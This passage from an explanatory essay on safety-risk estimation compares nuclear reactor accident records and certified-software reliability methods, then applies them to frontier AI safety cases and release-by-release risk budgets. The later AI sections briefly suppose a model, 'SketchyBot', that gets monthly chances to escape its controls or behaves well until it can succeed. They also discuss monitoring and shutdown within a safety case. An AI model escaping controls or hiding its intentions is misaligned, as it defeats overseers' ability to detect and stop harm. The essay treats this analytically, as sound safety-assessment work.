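That result depends heavily on the definition of an accident. Counting Fukushima once gives six accidents, and the chance of at least that many is about 1 in 7,000. Benjamin and colleagues count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the chance of three or more is about 4%. Another count cited by the NRC reaches 11 by including some early and experimental reactors. A public list of nuclear accidents from the International Atomic Energy Agency could settle part of this disagreement, but Rose and Sweeting (2016) found that the agency had none.

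The comparison also depends on which reactors we include. The 1 in 20,000 estimate comes from recent assessments of American plants. Those plants had run for about 3,840 reactor-years, with one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island. At the estimated rate, the expected number of accidents is 0.19 and the chance of at least one is about 17%, so the American record doesn't contradict the estimate.

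### Raju's test of the manufacturers' figures

Raju mainly challenged much lower estimates for reactors that foreign companies were supplying or hoped to supply to India. He treated every accident rate up to some high limit as equally likely, then updated on the accidents that had happened. He assumed at first that accidents were independent and that the rate was constant.

Let x be the claimed frequency multiplied by the 15,247 reactor-years, which is the expected total if the claim is true. When x is small and there have been n accidents, the probability that the true rate is no higher than the claim is approximately

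xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

The Russian VVER has a claimed frequency of 10⁻⁷, so x is about 0.0015. With eight accidents, the probability is about 10⁻³¹.

| | VVER (Russia) | EPR (France) | AP1000 (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed core-damage frequency per reactor-year | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected accidents in 15,247 reactor-years | 0.0015 | 0.011 | 0.0078 |
| Probability that the true rate is this low, counting eight accidents | 1 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
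| The same, counting Fukushima once | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| The same, counting Fukushima once and letting safety improve | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

Raju warns against taking the exact values seriously. Treating all rates as equally likely favours high ones, because they make up most of the range. But giving each power of ten equal weight instead only raises the VVER's 10⁻³¹ to about 7 × 10⁻²⁸.

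He also allowed for differences between countries. If French reactors are twice as safe as those elsewhere, each reactor-year in the rest of the world counts as two French ones, which gives 28,620 reactor-years in all. Five of the eight accidents released large amounts of radioactivity. Even with this allowance, the probability that the EPR's claimed frequency of such releases is right comes to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹.

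The result in the last row of the table depends on an assumption that manufacturers could dispute. Raju let the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, but assumed it had fallen by a factor of 50 at most. The EPR's claimed frequency is more than 700 times lower than the historical rate of about 1 in 1,900, so a manufacturer who stands by that claim would reject the limit of 50. Raju has shown that the claimed figures can't describe the reactors that have already run, but the manufacturers made them for different reactors.

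There are still reasons to distrust such a large improvement. Raju notes that Boeing expected the batteries in its new 787 aircraft to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. He also notes that suppliers refused to accept liability for reactor accidents in India. If the chance of an accident were 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, insuring a reactor against the legal maximum of about 25 billion rupees should cost about 2,500 rupees a year. A subjectivist would take the refusal as evidence that the suppliers believed an accident was more likely than the published figure, though they may also have feared that a future government would ignore the legal limit.

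### Are reactors similar enough to count together?

The NRC objects to dividing accidents by reactor-years because this treats all reactors as alike. Their designs, sites and operating rules differ, and the plant operators' assessments vary by more than a factor of ten within the United States. Plants also change after accidents. Three Mile Island led to new rules on operator training and emergency cooling.

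In *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC commissioner, Apostolakis (2014) illustrates the objection with an astronaut about to fly a mission after five similar ones. In one case, the first four succeeded and the fifth failed. In another, the first failed and the next four succeeded. Anyone who treats the missions as exchangeable must give the astronaut the same chance of success in both cases, although in the second case engineers may well have found and fixed the fault. Similarly, four US presidents were assassinated in 211 years, a rate of 1.9% a year, but Apostolakis doesn't think a modern president faces that risk.

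This is a good argument against using the world's accident rate as the estimate for a particular new reactor. But analysts could still check the assessments by adding up each plant's own estimate for each year and comparing the sum with the total number of accidents, whether or not the reactors are alike. Many of those estimates don't exist, though, because the industry began using probabilistic risk assessment systematically only in 1975, and a figure calculated today for an old reactor would benefit from hindsight.

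How much the industry has learned is also disputed. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on the data they used, but Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* notes that the accident rate fell from the 1960s until Chernobyl.

### Fukushima: one cause, several failures

Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju shows that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami in March 2011 disabled 12 at once, and three reactors melted down. If a flood that disables every generator comes once every 1,000 years, adding more generators in the same place won't bring the yearly risk of losing them all below 1 in 1,000.

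Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that calculations of core-damage frequency tend to come out too low because they can't account for dependence between the event that starts an accident and the protections meant to stop it. At Fukushima, for example, the tsunami started the accident and also destroyed the backup power.

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because each reactor contributed its own reactor-years. This is the right count to compare with the expected total. But his formula also assumes that accidents are independent, and these three were not, so counting them as one event is more accurate when judging how surprising the record is.

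Without assuming that accidents are independent, we can say only that the chance of eight or more is at most one-eighth of the expected number. For the VVER's figure, that limit is about 1 in 5,200, so the figure still can't describe the existing reactors. For the American average of 1 in 20,000, the limit is 9.5%, which isn't low enough to rule that average out. The eight accidents happened at five sites over 42 years, so one physical cause can't explain them all, but a shared error in how engineers assess risk could have made many of the estimates too low.

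### Which case is closer to AI models?

The Shuttle was one design that NASA flew repeatedly. When an accident revealed a fault, NASA could correct it on the remaining vehicles, so later flights benefited directly. The accident total is evidence about that design, although the design's risk changed over time.

Nuclear reactors come in many designs, but engineers estimate their risks by similar methods. A series of AI models is more like these reactors than like repeated Shuttle flights, because each new model can have abilities and faults that earlier ones lacked, while the developer may use largely the same tests and assessors. If a hundred such models produced ten failures against an expected total of one, the developer would have good reason to doubt its method of assessment but still wouldn't know the risk of the next model.

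Some AI releases are small updates rather than new systems, though, and early rocket failures show why that matters. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of several launch vehicles with the rates they attributed to known risks. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, the total rate was about ten times the rate from known risks. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. For the Delta, which engineers built from the earlier Thor rocket by replacing its unreliable parts, the two rates were about equal, because Thor's failures had already exposed most of the hidden faults. A regulator who multiplied every developer's estimate by three would have been about right for Atlas, too pessimistic about Delta and far too optimistic about Soyuz.

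## Certified software: confidence in a claim and the rate of failure

Assessors have to approve new flight-control software, and software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, before it has been used enough to measure how often it fails. Each approved system corresponds to the release of an AI model, and a failure is a dangerous malfunction during one flight or one emergency.

### Two probabilities in one judgement

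An assessor who approves such a system makes a claim about it, for example that it fails in at most one use in a million. She may be only 90% confident that the claim is true. The failure rate is a property of the software, while her confidence depends on what she knows about it, so more evidence could change her confidence even if the software stayed the same.

The phrase "99% likely to be safe" could describe a rate of failure, meaning that the system fails in 1% of its uses. It could also describe confidence in a claim, meaning that there is a 1% chance the assessor's claim is false. If the claim is false, the system might fail in 2% of its uses or in all of them.

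British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the plant originally needed shutdown software that failed at most once in 10,000 uses. Industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 uses would be acceptable, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, which extensive testing supported only after they had licensed the reactor.

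At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that reasonable confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 justified treating 1 in 1,000 as certain. Nobody could check this inference because nobody had stated how confident they were in either figure.

### Strigini's bound

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how to combine the two probabilities. We can call their result Strigini's bound. Suppose the assessor claims that the failure rate is at most q, and gives this claim a probability P of being true. If the claim is false, she trusts only some higher limit, Q. Her probability of a failure on the next use is then at most

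Pq + (1 − P)Q.

With P = 90%, q = one in a million and Q = 1, the bound is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. This is 100,000 times the rate she claimed, almost entirely because of the 10% chance that she is wrong.

The bound stays high even when Q is much lower than 1. A Q of 1 means that a system might fail every time if the claim about it is false, which is hard to believe of software that has passed any review. If an assessor is 99% confident in a failure rate of one in a billion, and sure that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 1 in 100,000. Raising her confidence to 99.9% would cut the bound by a factor of ten, but improving the claim to one in a trillion would hardly change it.

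The Sizewell reasoning therefore works only if the assessor is extremely confident. An earlier paper, *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007), worked out the case with Q = 1. In that case, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure.

Real assessors are much less sure than that. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 experts from several European countries a description of a safety-critical system and asked them to judge its failure rate. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed in fewer than 1 in 100 uses, yet the average rate implied by their opinions was about 1 in 100, because the small chance of a much higher rate raised the average.

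The bound applies to a single use. In the example with Q = 1, the 10% is the chance that the assessor has approved a system that always fails. This chance doesn't grow with use, so the probability of any failure in 100 uses is still about 10%. Treating the uses as 100 independent risks of 10% would wrongly imply that a failure was practically certain. Bishop and colleagues warn that a question about many uses needs its own worst case.

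### One hundred approved systems

Suppose an assessor approves 100 systems, each with at least 90% confidence that it fails no more than once in a million uses. She should expect up to ten of these claims to be false, whether or not the errors are independent.

How many systems will fail depends on how often those ten fail. The table shows how many systems fail at least once in their first 1,000 uses, assuming that exactly ten claims are false, that the other 90 systems fail once in a million uses, and that uses of the same system are independent.

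| Actual failure rate of the ten systems with false claims | Expected number of systems that fail |
|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 0.11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 |
| Every use | 10.1 |

The assessor made the same 100 statements in every row. In the top row, all ten false claims are nearly harmless, and the 90 sound systems contribute most of the expected total. In the bottom row, the sound systems contribute very little of it. A regulator can't work out which row to expect from her 90% confidence and her claimed failure rate of one in a million, because neither measures how wrong a false claim tends to be.

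The false claims may also share a cause, as in Judge C's case. If all of her 10% doubt is about a testing standard that all 100 developers followed, the expected number of false claims is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 100.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. Accidents like those of the Boeing 737 MAX expose false claims, but so do near misses and new analyses. If ten of 100 past claims turned out to be false, that would be evidence for a P of about 90%, provided the other 90 didn't include undiscovered false claims. The failure rates in those ten cases would be evidence about Q.

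### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate that all the aircraft of one type may together make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no worse than about one per billion hours.

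If a system runs for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. We can work this out using Judge B's random numbers from the hundred-release example. If every failure rate is equally likely, the rate is one random number, and each hour has its own random number too. All n hours pass without failure if the rate is the smallest of these n + 1 numbers, which has a chance of 1/(n + 1). For 2n hours the chance is 1/(2n + 1). The chance of getting through the second n hours after getting through the first is therefore (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over half.

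A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

Assessors approve aircraft anyway because they have evidence besides the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that careful design and review have made an assessor 95% confident that the software has no critical faults. After n hours without a failure, she can expect another 10n hours without one.

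Most of this comes from her starting confidence. If she is 95% sure before any testing that the software has no critical faults, she must give at least a 95% chance that it will never fail critically. Under the worst possible assumption about the other 5%, n hours without a critical failure raise the chance of getting through the next 10n hours without one to 96.4%, and the chance for the next n hours to 98.7%.

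Ten times n is still far short of an aircraft type's lifetime unless n is enormous. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that nobody needs assurance for the whole lifetime on the first day. About 10,000 hours of testing might be enough for the first few months and the first few aircraft. Their operation then provides the evidence for the next period, and so on. The fleet grows only as fast as the evidence does, although passengers on the early flights bear more of the risk.

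The starting confidence needs justifying. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults, so that a subjective probability is based on an observed frequency.

They also warn against confusing this subjective confidence in the claim with classical confidence, which describes the test. Only the subjective confidence can be used as P in Strigini's bound.

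### Conservative Bayesian inference

To update on test results, an assessor normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors have all of these, and Lohn's objection applies to those who fill the gaps with a convenient curve. When the data contain few or no failures, the choice of curve may determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the beliefs the assessor is willing to state. In the simplest version, from Bishop and colleagues, she states only one belief.

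1. She says how confident she is in a claim, for example 90% confident that the system fails in at most 0.05% of uses.
2. Many complete opinions fit this statement. The method considers all of them.
3. Before any testing, the worst of them puts the 90% exactly at a rate of 0.05% and the other 10% at a rate of 100%. This gives Strigini's bound with Q = 1.
4. Testing then produces n uses without a failure. This rules out a system that always fails, so the worst opinion has to change. It still puts 90% at 0.05%, but moves the other 10% to some lower rate, z.
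5. The method updates this opinion on the clean record by Bayes' rule, and chooses the z that makes a failure on the next use most likely.

If the assessor has confidence P in a rate of at most q, the probability to maximise in step 5 is

[Pq(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − P)z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [P(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − P)(1 − z)ⁿ].

After 100 uses without a failure, the worst z in this example is about 1.1%. A system with that failure rate has roughly a one-in-three chance of surviving 100 uses, whereas a very high z would almost certainly have caused a failure already and a very low z would do little harm.

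The table gives the resulting upper limit on the chance of failure at the next use, for the same claim of 0.05%. In the last column, the assessor splits her 90% confidence into a 50% chance that the system has no faults and a 40% chance that it has faults but meets the claim.

| Uses without a failure | 90% confident | 99% confident | 90% confident, including 50% for no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
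| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% | 0.061% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% | 0.019% |

Even a short period of operation without failures helps a great deal, because it quickly rules out the most dangerous possibilities. But if an assessor states only her confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.05%, her conservative estimate can never fall below 0.05%, however long the system runs without failing. This is because, under the most pessimistic opinion consistent with her stated confidence, the rate is exactly 0.05% if the claim is true. She can reach a lower estimate if she also has some confidence that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find that easier to defend than a claim that a flawed system has a tiny failure rate. A very simple program might be completely correct, and formal verification could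 be evidence of this.

### When the tests aren't independent

All these calculations assume that each test is independent of the others, given the failure rate. Software can easily violate this assumption because inputs often arrive in related sequences, such as successive sensor readings during one manoeuvre. A program that fails on one input may fail on the next few too, so failures come in clusters, with long stretches without failures between them.

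Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknowns: the overall failure rate, x, and the chance that one failure follows another, λ. The tests are independent if λ = x. If λ is higher, failures cluster. To keep the overall rate at x, the chance of a failure right after a success must then be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x), which is lower than x. The chance of n tests without a failure is therefore

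(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

A system with a failure rate of 1% has a 36.6% chance of passing 100 independent tests. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of passing all 100 rises to 89.6%. If a failure is always followed by another, the chance of passing is 99%, and the 100 tests provide no more evidence than one.

Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can make a clean record much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance to a failure rate of one in a million and a 10% chance to a rate of 1%. After 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the chance that the system has the higher rate falls to about 1 in 200,000. If she had also allowed a 5% chance that all the tests would succeed or fail together, the same record would leave that chance at about 1 in 180, and further clean tests would barely reduce it.

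Salako and Zhao ask the assessor to state, instead of a λ, how likely she thinks it is that failures cluster and how likely it is that they alternate with successes more than chance would predict. The method then finds the most pessimistic opinion consistent with those probabilities. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because it leaves out how easily an unreliable system might pass a long series of related tests.

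### What one failure does to a claim

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general version of the problem. The assessor can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and state a probability for each, and the test record can include failures. The method finds the lowest probability that the next m uses will all succeed. It goes back to assuming the tests are independent.

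In one example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed. If she treats every failure rate as equally likely, she needs 4,602 uses without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities this opinion gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. With the worst opinion that fits these probabilities, she needs 46,861 uses without a failure, about ten times as many, because she no longer assumes how probability is spread within each range.

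After a failure, the assessor may never be able to support the claim, however long the system then runs without failing. The worst opinion puts all the probability of the lowest range on a system that never fails, which the failure has ruled out. It puts all the probability of the middle range at that range's upper end, so the assessor can never claim a failure rate below that upper end. In the example, if the middle range reached beyond about 1 in 4,600, one failure would make the claim permanently impossible to support. If she had stated only two ranges, the method would give no assurance after a failure, even following millions of successes.

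Salako and Muhammad defend this result, which may seem too harsh, on the grounds that the method can only use the beliefs the assessor supplies. An assessor who wants a long clean record to count after a failure needs evidence that the system, though imperfect, is very reliable.

Developers normally fix the fault that caused a failure and then restart testing from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. If every failure rate is assumed equally likely before testing, one failure raises the total requirement from 4,602 uses to 9,229. The failure must have happened by use 4,602, so at least 4,627 uses remain, compared with 4,602 for a developer who restarts.

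### Replacing a system with one that should be better

A fix is a small case of replacing a proven system with a new one, where the developer would like to count the old system's record as evidence for the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that engineers have long done this for mechanical systems but that software raises its own difficulties. They propose a conservative Bayesian method. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the method supports claims about a replacement when there is evidence that it is "no worse" than the old system. The method also covers a system that moves to a new environment.

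How much the evidence for an old system supports a new one depends on how confident the assessor is that the new one is no worse. Suppose she is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and 95% confident that the new one is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new system also fails at most once in 10,000 uses. By the union bound, the chance that at least one belief is false is at most 1% + 5% = 6%, so she can be at least 94% confident that the new system meets this failure rate without testing it.

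This doesn't work for long. If the developer replaces the system ten times, and the assessor is 95% confident each time that the new version is no worse than the last, her doubts, including her doubt about the original system, add up to 51%. The original record then guarantees only 49% confidence in the latest version. Each new version needs new evidence to make up for the confidence lost in the replacement.

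An assessor who is certain that a new system is better than the old one still can't reuse her opinion of the old one. Suppose she gives the old system a 90% chance of failing once in a million uses and a 10% chance of failing once in 1,000. The new system then passes 10,000 independent tests. If she started with the same opinion about the new system, the tests would leave only a 1 in 200,000 chance that it has the higher rate. But the new version of a bad system may be only ten times better, failing once in 10,000 uses. Although safer, it would have a fault that is much harder to find by testing. It would have a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and after a pass there would be a 4% chance that she has such a system.

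Zhao and colleagues extend the method to self-driving cars, where a new version might contain a thoroughly retrained machine-learning component that developers can't prove correct. They suggest that prior confidence could instead rest on a simple, separate safety system that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor could then carry over more confidence from one version to the next if the safety system stayed the same, but a retrained component might still make mistakes that the safety system can't handle.

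### A safety case for a frontier AI model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an AI developer's safety claim. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They studied a safety case for the claim that releasing an AI model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its main argument is that the model can't help attackers much.

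The worked example covers a small part of the argument, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to revise the safety case within the next five, and the company has to shut the model down within one more. These steps and the assumptions behind them make seven items that must all hold.

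Barrett and colleagues gave the seven items illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. Their other method adds up the doubts about each item, as in the union bound, and these total 150%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. To reach 95% confidence in the claim by either method, each item needs a probability of about 99.3%.

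They think this would be extremely hard to achieve, especially for forecasts about people. One item requires the company's executives to shut down a profitable model within a day. The seven-day claim is also only part of the full safety case, so its parts would need even higher confidence. Even 95% might not be enough for a serious risk.

The items also depend on one another, because the same budget and team may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. The union bound holds despite this dependence, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming independence.

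One attempt to make the input probabilities less subjective used a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies made forecasts, received a summary of the panel's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. On 100 questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then assigned probabilities to eight possible objections to the safety case, seven of them between 62% and 73%. The objection that developers have incentives not to shut their models down received 67%.

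Ten repetitions gave similar figures, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, so the procedure is reproducible. It may still be inaccurate, because all 50 experts are the same model and probably make many of the same mistakes, which they would repeat if asked again.

The safety case relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of. If the assessor doubts the monitoring, she has to estimate the harm from an undetected attack, which she can't do without knowing what the attack would be. She therefore has no defensible value for Q in Strigini's bound.

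Barrett and colleagues took both methods of combining probabilities from Bloomfield and Rushby. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on how the argument works. A more thorough argument has more parts, so it gets a lower score.

Their new method treats parts differently according to their purpose. If testing and code analysis are two ways of ruling out the same fault, having both should raise confidence. Suppose each would miss the fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time, but if they miss it in the same cases, the figure could still be 10%. The old calculation still suits some arguments in which the doubts accumulate.

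Better rules for combining probabilities wouldn't by themselves produce a failure rate. The claim "no unacceptable cyber risk" is either true or false, so the assessor's confidence in it gives a P but no q or Q. If she were 95% confident in this claim for each of 100 models, she should expect up to five of the claims to be false, but she couldn't say how many attacks would follow. Barrett and colleagues describe an alternative, in which the developer claims that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. This gives the assessor a q, but she still has to judge Q, how high the risk could be if the claim is false.

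## Multiplying one AI risk estimate over many releases

Suppose an AI system called SketchyBot has a 5% chance of destroying the world if a company runs one copy of it for a month. If the company runs it for five years, disaster looks almost certain, because the chance of getting through all 60 months would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Running 60 copies for a single month would be just as dangerous.

This calculation works only if the judge would still say 5% for the last month after 59 months with nothing going wrong. Whether she should still say 5% depends on why she said it at the start.

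### Where the 5% comes from

Suppose the judge thinks SketchyBot is either completely safe or will destroy everything on its first day, and she gives the second possibility a probability of 5%. The chance of catastrophe is then 5% after one day and still 5% after five years, however many copies the company runs. Judge C took the same position in the hundred-release example, believing that one shared flaw would decide every outcome.

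Her doubt is *epistemic*, meaning she doesn't know which description of the world is correct but could find out. *Aleatory* uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when you know the correct description, as with a fair coin. Whether risks compound depends on whether they are independent, not on whether they are aleatory or epistemic.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of all possible questions, and training has fixed which ones, so the same question always gets the same answer. The user's uncertainty is then entirely epistemic, because the model isn't random but nobody knows which questions are dangerous. A safe answer to one question gives practically no information about the next, so the chance of at least one harmful answer still compounds, reaching 63% after 100 different questions and 99.3% after 500.

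Real randomness can also create a risk that is shared across months. Training starts from random numbers, and there might be a 5% chance that the numbers drawn make SketchyBot dangerous. The company draws them only once, so the risk in every later month depends on that draw.

Many risks probably lie somewhere in between. Engineers who run large computer systems expect most failures to come soon after they switch something on, so the first day could account for most of a month's risk. On the other hand, SketchyBot might get a new chance every month to escape from its controls. If the judge thinks a single 5% risk at the start and a constant 5% risk each month are equally likely descriptions, her chance of catastrophe over five years is

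0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 95.4% = 50.2%.

After one quiet month, she would estimate a 2.5% risk for the second. A quiet first month was equally likely under both descriptions, so she still gives each a probability of one half, but only one leaves any risk. After a quiet year, her monthly estimate would be 1.8%. She should lower it more slowly if she suspects that SketchyBot would behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding.

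A regulator who wants to know the risk of a five-year deployment should therefore ask about all five years, instead of multiplying a one-month estimate. The monthly estimate is still useful for deciding how long to run a system that may eventually become dangerous, or for estimating how much time there is to prepare.

Adding the monthly estimates also gives a strange result here, because 60 estimates of 5% sum to three, and the world can't end three times. The 5% for a later month applies only if the world is still there, so the judge has to multiply it by the chance of getting that far. The expected total is then

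0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁵⁹) = 0.954,

which equals the chance of catastrophe, as it must when there can be at most one. The examples below avoid this problem by using failures that the world can survive, such as a cyberattack that does billions of dollars of damage.

### Learning from quiet years

Forecasts of nuclear war raise the same problem. If the chance of war is 5% every year, independently of other years, the chance of a century without war is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Few people who estimate 5% for this year would accept 0.6% for the century, because after several peaceful decades they would conclude that 5% had been too high.

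We can calculate the size of this effect with Judge B's random numbers. If the unknown yearly rate is the smallest of 19 random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of war in the first year is 1 in 20. We then draw one more number for each of the next 100 years, and war breaks out in any year whose number is below the rate. The century is peaceful if the smallest of all 119 numbers is one of the original 19, which has a chance of 19/119, or 16%. This is 27 times the chance for independent years, although both forecasters said 5% for the first year. After 40 peaceful years, the forecaster who learns would have lowered her yearly estimate to 1.7%.

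The difference is smaller with lower estimates, but still large. If the chance of war in the first year is 1 in 70, the chance of at least one war in a century is 76% if the years are independent and 59% for the forecaster who learns.

The two forecasters also disagree about how long peace will last. At 5% a year, the one who treats years as independent expects war to take 20 years on average. The one who learns gives an even chance of war within 19 years, but her average wait is infinite because she can't rule out a rate extremely close to zero.

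Working backwards from many releases to one is no easier. Suppose a company says there is a 50% chance of at least one failure in its next 100 releases. If it regards the releases as independent and equally risky, this implies a 0.7% chance of failure for the next one. If it has an opinion like Judge B's, the figure is 1%. If it thinks one shared flaw will decide every outcome, the figure is 50%.

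### Releases that grow more capable

The forecaster who learns from quiet years treats the years as exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't affect her estimate. This is a reasonable first approximation when the danger stays roughly the same, but an AI company tries to make each model more capable than the last.

Suppose the first release has a 0.1% chance of failure, and each later release is 5% more likely to fail than the one before. The judge doesn't know that the risk is rising. She starts with the right estimate, treats the releases as exchangeable, and lowers her estimate after each release that doesn't fail.

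| Release | Actual chance of failure | Her estimate if there have been no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10% | 0.100% |
| 20th | 0.25% | 0.098% |
| 40th | 0.67% | 0.096% |
| 60th | 1.78% | 0.094% |

She first expected 0.06 failures in 60 releases, but the actual chances of failure add up to 0.35. More than half of that comes from the last 14 releases.

The first 46 releases would give her little evidence of her mistake. If outcomes are independent given these chances, the probability that all 46 pass is 84%. If the chance of failure had stayed at 0.1%, it would be 95.5%. A clean record is therefore only 1.13 times as likely under a constant risk as under a rising one.

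She needs information about the models themselves, such as what they can do and how well their safeguards work. If safeguards improve faster than capabilities, the risk could fall instead of rising, but the order of releases would still matter. Giving each generation of models its own unknown rate wouldn't help much, because each new generation would start with no record.

Counting every release may also overstate the total. Some risk might come only from the first model with a new ability, with later updates to that model adding almost nothing. If 60 releases include six such models, each with a 1% chance of failure, the expected number of failures is 0.06. Applying the 1% to all 60 releases would give 0.6, which is ten times too high.

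### A limit on each release

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that developers estimate the probability that their AI systems will cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period for which an evaluator has approved them. The estimate has to be below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. They define a catastrophe as devastation of a stated severity, such as thousands of deaths, that would have been unlikely without the AI systems' direct involvement.

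If a company makes one release a month for five years, and each of the 60 releases only just meets the 0.1% threshold for its window, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the releases are related. An industry of ten such companies would make 600 releases.

| | 60 releases | 600 releases |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cause decides every outcome | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Releases are independent | 5.8% | 45% |
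| Upper limit, however they are related | 6% | 60% |

Every release meets the same standard in all six cases. A regulator who considers a 0.1% chance of catastrophe acceptable might well object to a 45% chance, but a threshold for single releases would not stop the industry from reaching it.

Renewals also add to the total. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to reassess a system before extending its window, as they do when renewing certificates in other industries. Reassessment might reveal a new danger, but each renewal allows another period of risk. If a model runs for three one-year windows at 0.1% each, its total risk is at most 0.3%.

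Their proposal deals better with copies. An evaluator assesses a whole "macrosystem", which includes the AI models, the other software and the people who keep it safe. In their example, this covers millions of copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The developer has to consider what the parts could do alone and together, so it can't meet the threshold by assessing only one copy. A regulator could extend this by treating everything a company runs in a year as one macrosystem. The 0.1% threshold would then apply to the company's total risk for the year, however many models it released.

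Clymer and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for worse outcomes. They also want auditors to keep checking whether the safety argument still holds, and to withdraw approval if it doesn't. This could limit the damage from a common cause of failure, because auditors who find a flaw in one model might withdraw approval for others before those fail too.

### A budget for the whole series

A regulator can also set a limit on the total risk and divide it by the number of releases. If she will accept at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe over 60 releases, she can allow each release 1%/60, or about 0.017%. By the union bound, this keeps the total risk at or below 1% however the releases depend on one another. For independent releases, the limit is barely stricter than necessary, since each could be allowed 0.01675% instead of 0.01667%. It is much stricter than necessary only if the releases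 tend to fail together. If one cause decides every outcome, each release could be allowed the full 1%.

No company could prove a figure as low as 0.017% from its record, because that would take about 18,000 releases without a failure. The assessor's doubt about her own methods could also easily exceed 0.017%, as with certified software.

The regulator may not know how many releases there will be. She could allow a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in the first year, 0.25% in the second, and so on, halving the allowance each year so that the total never exceeds 1%. With 12 releases a year, each could have a risk of up to 1 in 2,400 in the first year, but only 1 in 38,400 in the fifth. The limit would become stricter as the models became more capable, and a company might be unable to meet it.

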